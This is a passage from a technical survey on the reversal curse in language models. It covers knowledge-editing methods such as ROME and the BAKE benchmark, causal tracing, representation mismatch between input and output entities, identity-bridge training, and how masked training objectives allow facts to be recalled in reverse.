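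The gap is much larger for text that almost always appears in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Whole sentences are harder to recall than names, and GPT-4 is an older model, so these results are not directly comparable with GPT-5's. But we would expect a gap this large if a model learns to recall in reverse mainly from text that runs in that direction.

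GPT-4 did better with the Bible when it could write out its steps. To find the verse before a given one, it wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with the new number. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the many copies of the Bible online, in which verse numbers appear both before and after the verses.

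## What edited facts show about the object side

Model editing lets researchers test reversal without guessing the orders in which a model saw a fact during training. An editing method makes a trained model state a new fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The fact is usually false, and the training text is unlikely to contain it in either order. The inserted statement serves as the training sentence, with the Eiffel Tower as the subject and Rome as the object. If the edited model could then name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with Rome, the edit would have created that link.

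### Writing one fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle MLP layer acts as a memory, in which the matrix $W$ turns a key into a value ($Wk = v$). To test this, they built an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only $W$. ROME changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris in three steps.

1. It finds the key. ROME runs the subject's name $s$ through the model and records the activations that enter $W$ at the last token. These vary with the text before the name, so ROME averages them over $N = 50$ short random openings $x_j$:

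$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

2. It finds the value. With the model's weights frozen, ROME replaces the layer's output at that token with a vector $z$. It then adjusts $z$ until the model predicts the new object $o^*$ ("Paris") after a prompt $p$ about the building's location:

$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \; + \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

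The first term is small when the new object is likely. The second grows if the model's continuation of $p'$, "Space Needle is a", drifts from the original. Penalizing this drift helps preserve what the model knows about the subject.

3. It changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

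The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and using its inverse keeps changes to other memories small. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = \alpha(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

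The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the edit that a key activates. It is 1 for the subject's key and 0 for a key with no overlap in this sense. In the earlier two-fact memory, making Paris the capital of Japan changes the matrix as follows (taking $C$ as the identity, since the keys there are orthonormal):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

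Only the first column, for Paris, changes. A query that starts from "Japan" produces its own key, which would need a fourth column, and the edit writes nothing there. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* measured $\alpha$ in a model that fills in masked tokens. After a forward edit, $\alpha$ averaged about 0.6 for paraphrases of the edited statement but 0.08 for reverse questions.

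ROME works well in the forward direction. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false statements from their CounterFact dataset. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true object had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. But the team also noted that each edit works in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits.

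### Prompts that leave out the subject

Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tested this, mostly on GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote as if the tower stood there, but only when the prompt named the tower. When the prompt left out the name, the model wrote about Rome's Colosseum, as it would have without the edit. When asked about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there. Thibodeau swapped the subject and object of many other edits and always got the same result.

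An edit can fail when the prompt leaves out the subject's name, even if the question still goes from subject to object. Thibodeau edited a model to change the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave the new answer when the prompt contained her name, but it still answered French when the prompt identified her through one of her films. These are all chosen examples, and Thibodeau doesn't measure how often edits fail in this way.

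In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" and "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". The edit did not create a link from Rome to Canada or remove the one from Ottawa to Canada.

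The team also tested two relations between countries and their capitals more systematically, in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME succeeded on 96–100% of these edits in the forward direction, but scored much lower in reverse. Edits could also fail to carry over to a synonym. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for whom to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token use rather than knowledge. The capital results can be explained by a weaker claim, that ROME attaches the new value to the key that one particular name produces, and a different name may not activate it.

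### The BAKE benchmark

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, measured the effect on thousands of edits. Their benchmark is called BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing). Each edit starts from two facts in the database Wikidata that share a relation, for example that Paris is the capital of France and London is the capital of England. The edit replaces the first object with the second, so that Paris becomes the capital of England. BAKE then asks two kinds of reverse question:

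- an open one, "What is the capital of England?", to which the desired answer is now Paris
- a yes-or-no one, whether the capital of England is Paris.

ChatGPT wrote the wording for each relation and its inverse. The team kept an edit only if the unedited model answered the open question with London rather than Paris. Every model therefore scores 0% before editing and gets no credit for a false answer it already gave. The open questions cover 4,694 edits and 25 relations, each of which should have only one right answer in reverse.

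An open answer counts as correct if the model gives Paris a higher probability than London. This test is lenient, since Paris does not have to be the top answer, but the edit has to outweigh a fact the model has already learned. Forward answers are scored the same way: the new object must be more probable than the old one.

In an expanded version of the paper, Xu and colleagues compared nine editing methods on five models. On LLaMA-3 8B, a more recent method called AlphaEdit recalled 98.45% of the edits forward and 0.88% in reverse. The pattern was similar for LLaMA-2 7B:

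| Method | How it inserts the fact | Forward | Reverse, open | Reverse, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains one layer on the edit | 97.9% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| MEND | A second network converts the training signal into a weight change | 90.8% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| ROME | Writes one key and value into one layer | 99.4% | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | Spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers | 99.7% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
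| RECT | Limits how much the weights change | 98.4% | 1.0% | 37.4% |
| AlphaEdit | Restricts the change to directions that barely affect existing knowledge | 99.1% | 0.8% | 37.6% |
| GRACE | Keeps edits in a separate table of hidden states | 98.1% | 2.5% | 41.9% |
| WISE | Keeps edits in an added memory module | 99.7% | 3.1% | 43.9% |
| IKE | States the new fact in the prompt | 96.3% | 45.8% | 76.5% |

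The exception is IKE, which doesn't change the model. It puts the new fact in the prompt, where attention can copy the subject's name. On LLaMA-3 8B, it reached 51.78% on the open reverse questions, well below the near-perfect scores GPT-3 achieved when Berglund and colleagues gave it invented facts in the prompt. This may be because a BAKE prompt contradicts something the model has learned, whereas nothing in GPT-3's training conflicted with the invented facts.

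Most methods score much higher on the yes-or-no questions than on the open ones. As in the multiple-choice tests, the question names the subject, so the model could answer it with the forward lookup. But an edit could also raise the yes-or-no scores by making the model more likely to answer yes, so they are hard to interpret.

Ma, Gu and colleagues compared the average log-probabilities of the desired and original answers in LLaMA-2 before and after editing. No method they tested made the desired answer more likely, and in some cases it became less likely. The original answer's probability barely changed, with one exception.

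The exception was KN, an older method that changes a small number of MLP units. It had the best open reverse score on LLaMA-2 in that version of the paper, 12.7%. But KN made the desired answer less likely, and its score improved only because it reduced the original answer's probability even more, which narrowed the gap between them. On GPT-J, KN scored 41.1% in reverse and only 39.0% forward, so its reverse score can hardly reflect a fact the model had learned.

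### What a subject-side edit can show

BAKE can't establish that language models store facts only under the subject, because ROME and its relatives MEMIT and AlphaEdit take their key from the subject by design. Even if a model stored every natural fact twice, once under each name, an edit that wrote only under "Paris" would leave the entry under "England" unchanged, and BAKE would give the same result.

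Fine-tuning here trains the model only on the forward statement, although it does not choose a key in advance. Its failure therefore repeats the original result on invented people and adds little evidence about how models store natural facts.

The edits provide some evidence against the model using a single record to answer queries in both directions. If an edit rewrote such a record, the reverse answer should change along with the forward one. In the Canadian example, the model still gave Canada as the answer when queried from Ottawa, even after ROME had replaced Ottawa as the forward answer. This evidence is limited because the edit may have overridden the original record without rewriting it.

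Ma, Gu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a method called BIRD, which adds terms to the second step of ROME. One term pulls the representation of the subject, Paris, towards the representation of England plus that of the inverse relation. BIRD therefore optimizes the value to link the two names in both directions, but still inserts it only at the subject's last token. On LLaMA-2, BIRD scored 0.28% on the open reverse questions and 42.7% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.26% and 40.8% for ROME in the same set of runs. A better value makes little difference to an open reverse question, presumably because "England" does not produce the key that retrieves it.

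A fair test of the object side would involve writing a second entry whose key is taken at "England" and whose value produces "Paris". Editors for masked diffusion models can do this with some success. In certain small models with a bilinear structure, edits spread to related facts.

BAKE's filter hints that natural facts can have an object-side entry. Before each edit, the model had to answer the reverse question with the original subject, such as London for England. It therefore had some way to get from the object to the subject, and the edit left it intact. Edits under the subject's key can't show whether the model used a two-way association, as Calderon and colleagues would argue, or a separate fact learned from text that puts the country first.

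### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test the conclusions they had drawn from causal tracing, and on average the results agreed. Edits worked best at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, they generalized best to new wordings at layer 18, which is among the middle layers they had identified through tracing. This suggested that the edits succeeded because they changed the place where the model stored the fact.

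Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference one fact at a time. They chose 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing on five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at different depths. They then edited the same fact with ROME at different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability it achieved:

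$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

Hase and colleagues found that edits do not work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact, though they should if edits work by changing the stored fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4–9, which ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within those layers still succeeded.

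There was little variation in editing success for tracing to explain, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. However, the result also held for other measures of success, such as performance on paraphrases, and for GPT-2 XL. The team also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a known fact and strengthening one, with several editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was strongest when the team trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, which is the task most like causal tracing.

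Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the information the model has gathered in others. Many layers could then hold a given fact, even if only some of them do. On this view, tracing shows which hidden states carry the information during recall, while editing shows where a change to the weights can control the answer.

Other work weakens the case that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location in a model. They found a case where edits at randomly chosen locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL write "is" instead of "are" after a particular plural subject, so the method's success is not specific to facts.

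These results contradict the claim that causal tracing can identify the one layer that stores a particular fact. There is better evidence that the subject's last token is important. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at this position, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. They note that comparing tokens fact by fact would give stronger evidence. The earlier knockout experiments, which do not rely on edits, also support the role of these layers.

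The lookup explanation of the reversal curse needs only this weaker claim, since it does not depend on which layers hold a fact.

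## The same entity represented differently as input and as output

A model that learns to complete "Tom Cruise's mother is" learns when to produce the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer. According to the lookup explanation, this doesn't help when the model reads her name, because training stored nothing under it. Wang and Sun ask what would have to change for the learning to carry over.

They propose that a transformer represents the same entity in two ways and has no reason to connect them. When the model reads a subject's name, it assembles a representation of the entity from the tokens, in its lower layers. When it predicts an object, the representation of that entity forms in the upper layers, on the way to the output. The reverse query needs each entity in the role that training left out:

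| | Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward training | Read (lower layers) | Predicted (upper layers) |
| Reverse query | Predicted (upper layers) | Read (lower layers) |

Wang and Sun call this mismatch "inconsistency". They regard it as a case of the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a system treats information it processes in separate places as belonging to one thing. They also propose a second cause, entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others.

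Nanda's argument starts from a similar difference, but Wang and Sun treat it as a design problem. If they are right, a model that has to represent an entity the same way as input and as output should learn to reverse facts.

### One vector for each entity

In the first experiment, each invented entity was a single learned vector instead of a name. The model received the subject's vector and a relation, and had to pick the object's vector from those of all the entities, so the same vectors served as inputs and outputs. Some pairs appeared in both directions during training, which taught the model which relations were inverses. The test covered pairs that had appeared in only one direction.

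Ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts in this setting. Their mean reciprocal rank on the missing directions was between 0.81 and 0.98.

The training rule shows how this can happen. Let $h_{s,r}$ be the final hidden state that the model computes from the subject and the relation, $w_o$ the vector of the correct object, and $p_o$ the probability the model currently gives it. With the usual loss, one training step changes the object's output vector by

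$$\Delta w_o = \eta\,(1 - p_o)\,h_{s,r}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every step on a forward fact therefore adds to the object's vector a little of the state computed from its subject. If the model uses $w_o$ only for output, this has no effect on how it reads the object. If it also reads the object through $w_o$, the object now carries a trace of its subject even when it appears alone, which is what a pointer to the subject requires. The later layers still have to learn to use that trace, and the pairs trained in both directions give them the chance.

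Sharing a vector between input and output seems to make reversal possible without guaranteeing it. Reusing the same vectors did not prevent the reversal curse in the minimal model that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analysed, but those vectors were fixed, so nothing could accumulate in them. Their 24-layer model is harder to reconcile with Wang and Sun's result, since its entities were single tokens and it still failed. It had only 140 two-way pairs from which to learn that the relations were inverses, which may have been too few.

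Wang and Sun then gave every entity a two-token name and trained transformers to predict the tokens in the usual way. Accuracy on the missing directions was 0.0%.

With two-token names like these, the training step above changes the output vector for a token such as "Mary", which every Mary shares. The model builds its representation of the whole name only at the second token, and it never has to predict that representation. However, the new set-up differs from the old one both in making the model assemble each entity from pieces and in applying the loss to tokens instead of entities. The next experiment kept the two-token names but applied the loss to entities again.

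### Predicting the entity instead of its name

For this, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that learns to predict a representation of the missing content and not the content itself. Training on a fact has three steps:

1. An encoder reads the tokens of a name and turns them into one vector for the entity.
2. A predictor takes the subject's vector and the relation, and produces a guess $q$ at the object's vector.
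3. A contrastive loss rewards the model when $q$ is closer to the encoder's vector for the right object than to its vectors for other entities.

The loss, called InfoNCE, usually has the form

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot c_o / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot c_j / \tau)}$$

where $c_j$ is the encoder's vector for entity $j$, $c_o$ is the one for the correct object, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The comparison with other entities is essential. Without it, the encoder could give every entity the same vector, and the predictor would always be right.

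The same encoder produces an entity's vector when it is the subject and its target vector when it is the object. Learning to predict Mary Lee Pfeiffer therefore also changes the representation the model forms when it reads her name. The conditions are the same as in the one-vector experiment, except that the model computes the vector from tokens.

The models recovered much of the ability to reverse facts. The shallowest model scored highest, at 0.864, whereas ordinary training on the same kind of names had given it no such ability. The training data did not state the missing facts in reverse, and the model did not need to see later tokens. But the score fell to 0.230 as the models got deeper, so a shared representation was not enough by itself.

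### Entanglement

Wang and Sun attribute much of the remaining failure to entanglement. When each entity has its own vector, a training step can change that vector without changing the others. An encoder computes all its vectors with the same weights, so a change made for one entity affects others too.

The size of this side effect follows from the formula for an MLP layer. Suppose that entity $A$ activates the layer's units by amounts $\alpha_u$ and entity $B$ by amounts $\beta_u$. If $v_u$ is the value stored at unit $u$, the layer's outputs for the two entities are

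$$c_A = \sum_u \alpha_u v_u, \qquad c_B = \sum_u \beta_u v_u$$

A training example about $A$ produces an error signal $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $c_A$. Each value contributed to $c_A$ in proportion to its activation, so its share of the correction has the same proportion:

$$\Delta v_u = -\eta\,\alpha_u\,\delta$$

Substituting this into the two outputs gives

$$\Delta c_A = -\eta\,(\alpha \cdot \alpha)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta c_B = -\eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\delta$$

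Entity $B$ moves in the same direction as $A$, although the example had nothing to do with it, and the distance depends on the overlap $\alpha \cdot \beta$. If $A$ activates three units by $(1, 1, 0)$ and $B$ by $(0, 1, 1)$, then $\alpha \cdot \alpha = 2$ and $\alpha \cdot \beta = 1$, so $B$ moves half as far as $A$. If they have no active units in common, $B$ stays where it is. (The calculation keeps the activations fixed. In a real model they change too, which gives entities further ways to affect each other.)

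To recall a fact in the forward direction, a model only needs the subject's representation to lead to the right object, and it is trained to do this. Answering the reverse question depends on the faint trace that forward training leaves in the object's representation. If training on thousands of other facts also changes that representation, the trace may no longer identify one subject.

The effect of depth fits this explanation, since every extra layer in the encoder adds weights that all entities share. The effect of shared names also fits. When more entities had name tokens in common, their activations overlapped more, and the models got worse at reversing facts.

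Wang and Sun then reduced the overlap directly with memory layers, which replace an ordinary MLP layer with a much larger table of keys and values. Each input activates only a few entries in the table, and two entities rarely activate the same ones, so $\alpha \cdot \beta$ is usually close to zero. A wider MLP layer would also reduce the overlap on average, but each entity would still activate many of the layer's units.

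Memory layers further improved reversal in the JEPA models, but standard transformers with memory layers still failed. Keeping entities separate therefore helps only if the model already uses the same representation to read an entity and to predict it.

### How far these experiments go

The experiments change one proposed cause at a time, and reversal succeeds or fails as Wang and Sun predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between reversal and some feature of the hidden states. However, predicting in concept space also makes the task easier, because the model only has to choose among entities the encoder can represent. It never has to write "Tom" and save "Cruise" for the next position, which Nanda considers a separate difficulty. The JEPA results show that a model can find the right subject from the object, but not that it could then produce the subject's name.

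These results also come from synthetic data, with invented entities and one-to-one relations. Before training, someone has to mark which tokens make up an entity so that the encoder can produce a vector for it. Wang and Sun acknowledge this limit. Ordinary text has no such marks, and it can refer to the same person as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", "his mother" and "she".

The place isn't clear from the hidden states either. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) removed the output of one attention or MLP block at a time while a model processed an entity's name. Outside the first layer, removing any single block did not noticeably change the final representation, and the paper concludes that there is no clear point at which the representation is complete. A method that needs one finished vector per entity would have to choose a layer more or less arbitrarily.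 Dividing the model into lower layers for reading and upper layers for predicting is also a simplification, though it matches the broad pattern in the knockout experiments.

### Whether models misunderstand the inverse relation

Wang and Sun attribute the problem to how models represent entities. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found evidence against a simpler explanation, that models have not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". The models they trained from scratch correctly answered more than 95% of questions that replaced "father" with "son" but kept the names in the same order as in training.

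That score is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. Each of the 500 test families had three people, linked by one inverse relation and one symmetric relation, such as friendship, and each person had a job. The text stated each relationship in only one direction, so anyone named first in such a sentence was followed by only one other person. A model could therefore ignore the word "son" and still give the right name. Some models apparently did something like this. Those trained on 2,000 complete families scored above 95% on the stored facts, but they almost always failed to complete prompts about two new people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of".

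With 10,000 complete families and ten differently worded paragraphs about each, models filled in the blank correctly 95% of the time for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones. Accuracy rose abruptly, and it did so too when the team kept training an existing GPT-2 model, which went from 6% to about 99% on inverse relations after 50,000 families. Zhu, Liu and colleagues caution that a model might solve some of these prompts by shallow matching, because the prompts mention so few people.

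Symmetric relations provide a cleaner test. "Friend" is its own inverse, so a model cannot fail for lack of a word for the opposite relation. Yet accuracy fell by a similar amount for symmetric and asymmetric relations when the query reversed the order of the names, which should not happen if misunderstanding inverses caused the reversal curse. The models also did much worse on reverse questions that used the same relation word as the training data, such as "who is the father of B?"

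The text described jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef"), and accuracy was nearly the same whether the question asked for the job or the person.

At best, the models correctly answered about half of the reverse questions about people. One reason they did this well may be that the team shuffled the sentences in each paragraph. A sentence about B's job could come before the sentence that named A as B's father, so training sometimes rewarded the model for predicting A after B. A model would also score 50% if it had learned who belonged to a family and picked at random between the other two members.

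These results count against the idea that models fail because they haven't learned the inverse relation. But the results don't favour Wang and Sun's explanation over the lookup explanation, because both predict that the order of the names matters. The tests covered only a few relations in template-based text, and the team did not compare forward and reverse recall in the existing GPT-2 model.

### The identity bridge

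If a model represents an entity differently when reading it and when predicting it, training examples that link the two representations might repair the mismatch. In the simplest examples, the same entity is both the question and the answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) introduced these examples to address a related failure. A model may learn who wrote a novel and where that author was born, but not be able to say where the novel's author was born.

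They tested for a mismatch by moving hidden states in a small GPT-2-style model. In the example, they gave the model the novel and the relation "author", took the hidden state from which it predicted the author, and put that state where the author's name would normally stand in the question about the birthplace. If the model's representations of the author as output and as input were interchangeable, it should have named the city. It failed completely on the combinations it had not trained on. After the team added examples that mapped each author to itself, the substitution worked.

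This is the most direct evidence that a model can represent the same entity in two incompatible ways. When the team kept these examples for only some of the linking entities, accuracy on the two-step questions closely followed the proportion they kept. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Feature Resemblance* that, in a simplified mathematical model, such examples align an entity's representation as an output with its representation as an input. Without them, the two representations stay nearly at right angles.

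But under standard settings, the GPT-2-style models could answer correctly without merging the representations. In a plot of the hidden states, the state for "the author of this novel" moved towards the state for the author only when Lin, Chen and Xu used a strong penalty on large weights or started training from very small ones. They conclude that the models trained under standard settings had learned a direct association from the novel to the city.

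Ma and colleagues applied the idea to the reversal curse. Their one-layer model needed only plain identities. For the version that worked in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they turned each married couple into three kinds of question and answer:

| Question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | States the fact (six copies) |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | Replaces the plain identity for Alice |
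| The name of Bob is? | Bob | Identity for Bob |

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" The training data never pair this question with "Alice", but a model could infer the answer from them by analogy. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, which may lead the model to represent them alike. If it does, what it learns about the wife of "Alice's husband" also applies to Bob.

The success rate of about 50% held for parents and children as well as for couples. Ma and colleagues report 40% in their ICLR conference abstract. Repeating the forward fact helped a lot, presumably because it strengthened the link between the two descriptions of Bob. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also mattered, as it did in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. Accuracy was 12% with a penalty of 0.15, peaked at 55% with 0.30 and dropped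 to 33% with 0.45. The penalty favors reusing structure across facts over storing each one separately.

Many of the remaining errors may come from copying. A model can answer "The wife of Alice's husband is?" by repeating the name in the question, without using the stored fact. To measure copying, the team counted how often the model answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". Within the first few training steps, it did this almost every time. The rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. When the team used plain identities ("The name of Alice is Alice") instead of rephrased ones, the copying rate reached about 60%, and the model never learned to reverse the facts.

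The success of the identity bridge partly supports the mismatch account. The first and third rows of the table connect the representation of Bob that the model derives from Alice with the one it forms when it reads his name, the connection Wang and Sun consider missing. Reversal also became much harder with longer names, as it did in Wang and Sun's models.

But the second row also supplies part of the missing direction, because its answer is "Alice". Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from other training methods that reversal requires the subject itself to be a prediction target. That is not sufficient, since the failed version, "The name of Alice is Alice", also has Alice as its target. The model apparently has to predict "Alice" from something that stands for Bob. If so, the bridge both creates an entry that leads to Alice and makes it reachable from Bob's name, which fits the lookup explanation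 as well as the mismatch account.

The reversal curse also does not require a mismatch between input and output representations. It appeared in Ma and colleagues' one-layer model, which used the same vectors for both but had no entry from object to subject.

It is also unclear why existing language models would need an identity bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu asked versions of the open model OLMo 2 to repeat a name from the prompt, which they did with high accuracy. The team takes this as a sign that ordinary training already builds a kind of bridge. But an attention head can copy a name without connecting it to any stored fact, so a model could pass this test and still represent Bob in two incompatible ways. Copying would also explain why plain identities did so little for Llama, which could satisfy them that way. A better test would be to move hidden states between questions, as in the two-step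 experiment. One could take the state from which the fine-tuned Llama predicts "Bob" after "Alice's husband" and use it in place of Bob's name in the reverse query. If the rephrased bridge works by aligning representations, this should lead to "Alice".

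## What changes inside models that can answer in both directions

A model that can name both Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might store one record of the fact and use it to answer both questions, or it might store two entries, one under each name. If there is a single record, training or editing the fact in one direction should also change the answer in the other, whereas separate entries can appear and change independently.

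Most models that can answer in both directions learned by filling in hidden tokens. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reversal curse to the training objective, which determines the tokens a model learns to predict and the tokens it predicts them from.

### Hiding the subject during training

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with two masked methods. In the first, masked language modelling, the model predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. The second keeps an autoregressive model but puts a masked copy of each sentence before the full one. If "A > B" stands for a fact with subject A and object B, the training text might be "(blank) > B" followed by "A > B". The model learns to generate the full sentence one token at a time.

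They tested both methods on several sets of invented facts. The simplest set used three-token facts with 1,000 entities and 20 relations, which gave 40,000 sentences counting both directions. The team withheld the reverse of only 200 facts. Another set compared made-up things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a third used the invented celebrities from the original work on the reversal curse. Each set stated many other facts in both directions, so the models could learn which relations were inverses.

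Next-token training scored close to zero on the withheld directions. The masked methods did better, but only if the masking sometimes hid the subject:

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked copy before the sentence | Subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

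(On the last two sets, the first column comes from BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the second from Gemma-3 4B, so the gap between the methods may partly reflect the models.)

The masked-copy method shows most clearly that training has to make the model recall the subject from the object. When the copy hides the subject, the model reads B and then has to write A, so the training text contains the missing order. On the lookup account, this should create an entry under B. When the copy leaves the subject visible, the model still has to write A in the full sentence, but it can repeat A from a few tokens earlier, and reversal accuracy drops to zero.

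For masked language modelling, hiding only the subject did not work reliably on the three-token facts. Only the version that hid both the subject and the object worked consistently. The masked-copy method may need less masking because the model also always has to predict the object in the full sentence.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They trained a masked model on "A > B" sentences, hiding the subject and the relation but never the object. The model received B as input at every training step and used it to predict A, yet it scored 0% when asked for the object of A. A record that worked in both directions should have let the model retrieve B from A. This result is some of the best evidence that the two directions are stored as separate entries, although a model that never has to output certain names in training may also fail to learn to produce them in any context.

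The successful models had learned an association that depended on the relation as well as the entity, not simply that A and B belong together. When the prompt was "glon are more dangerous than", which reverses the names but keeps the relation, they never answered "femp".

### Comparing a fact with its reverse

The same team then looked for a shared record inside the models. They recorded the activations within the MLP layers at the answer slot, the position from which the model predicts the missing entity. For a pair of these vectors $x$ and $y$, they calculated the cosine distance, which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction:

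$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

The vector for a forward query was far from the vector for its reverse, on average across 20 facts. In the model trained with masked language modelling, it was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact. In the masked-copy model, facts about the same subject were closer together, but a fact was still far from its reverse.

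Two distant vectors could still have a regular connection, if the model always moved from a fact to its reverse in the same way. To check for this, the team subtracted one vector from the other:

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = x_{A > B} - x_{B < A}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = x_{A > B} - x_{\text{other fact}}$$

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the masked-copy model, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact. In the other model, the probe mainly confused reversals with jumps to other facts about the same subject. They conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

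These measurements are weaker evidence than the training experiments. They cover only twenty facts, and the distances suggest that the masked-copy model groups facts by subject, while the probe suggests that the other model does instead. The team also notes that a linear probe would miss a nonlinear mapping.

The choice of position is a more serious problem. At the answer slot, the forward state has to lead to B and the reverse state to A, so they would differ even if the model drew both answers from one record. In the small memory that linked Paris to France, for example, a single matrix gave different vectors when read forwards and backwards. Distance between the states at the answer slot shows that the model is about to produce different words, but gives little evidence about whether the weights behind them are shared.

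### How one sentence can train two entries

Masked diffusion language models use masked training at large scale. They generate text by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps. During training, a random share of each text is hidden, so "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" sometimes appears without his name, and the model has to predict it from hers.

This does not fully explain why such models can answer reverse queries. In the training sentence, the mother's name stands to the right of the gap, while in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" it stands to the left. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* studies why learning from one arrangement carries over to the other, using a model with a single attention layer. The score of token $A$ at a hidden position $i$ is

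$$z_i(A) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A,\,x_k}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $k$, and $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly reading $B$ supports the answer $A$. In most current models, a token's position affects only the attention weights, so $Y_{A,B}$ is the same number wherever $B$ stands. If $B$ appears once, a training step that predicts $A$ from it with learning rate $\eta$ changes that number by

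$$\Delta Y_{A,B} = \eta\,\alpha_{i,j}\,\bigl(1 - p_i(A)\bigr)$$

where $j$ is the position of $B$. The change is always positive, and any later query that attends to $B$ can use it, whichever side of the gap $B$ is on.

The opposite link, from reading $A$ to producing $B$, is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$. Which of the two a sentence trains depends on what the model has to predict:

| Training on a sentence with A before B | Link from A to B | Link from B to A |
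|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Trained | Not trained |
| Masked, with the object B hidden | Trained | Not trained |
| Masked, with the subject A hidden | Not trained | Trained |

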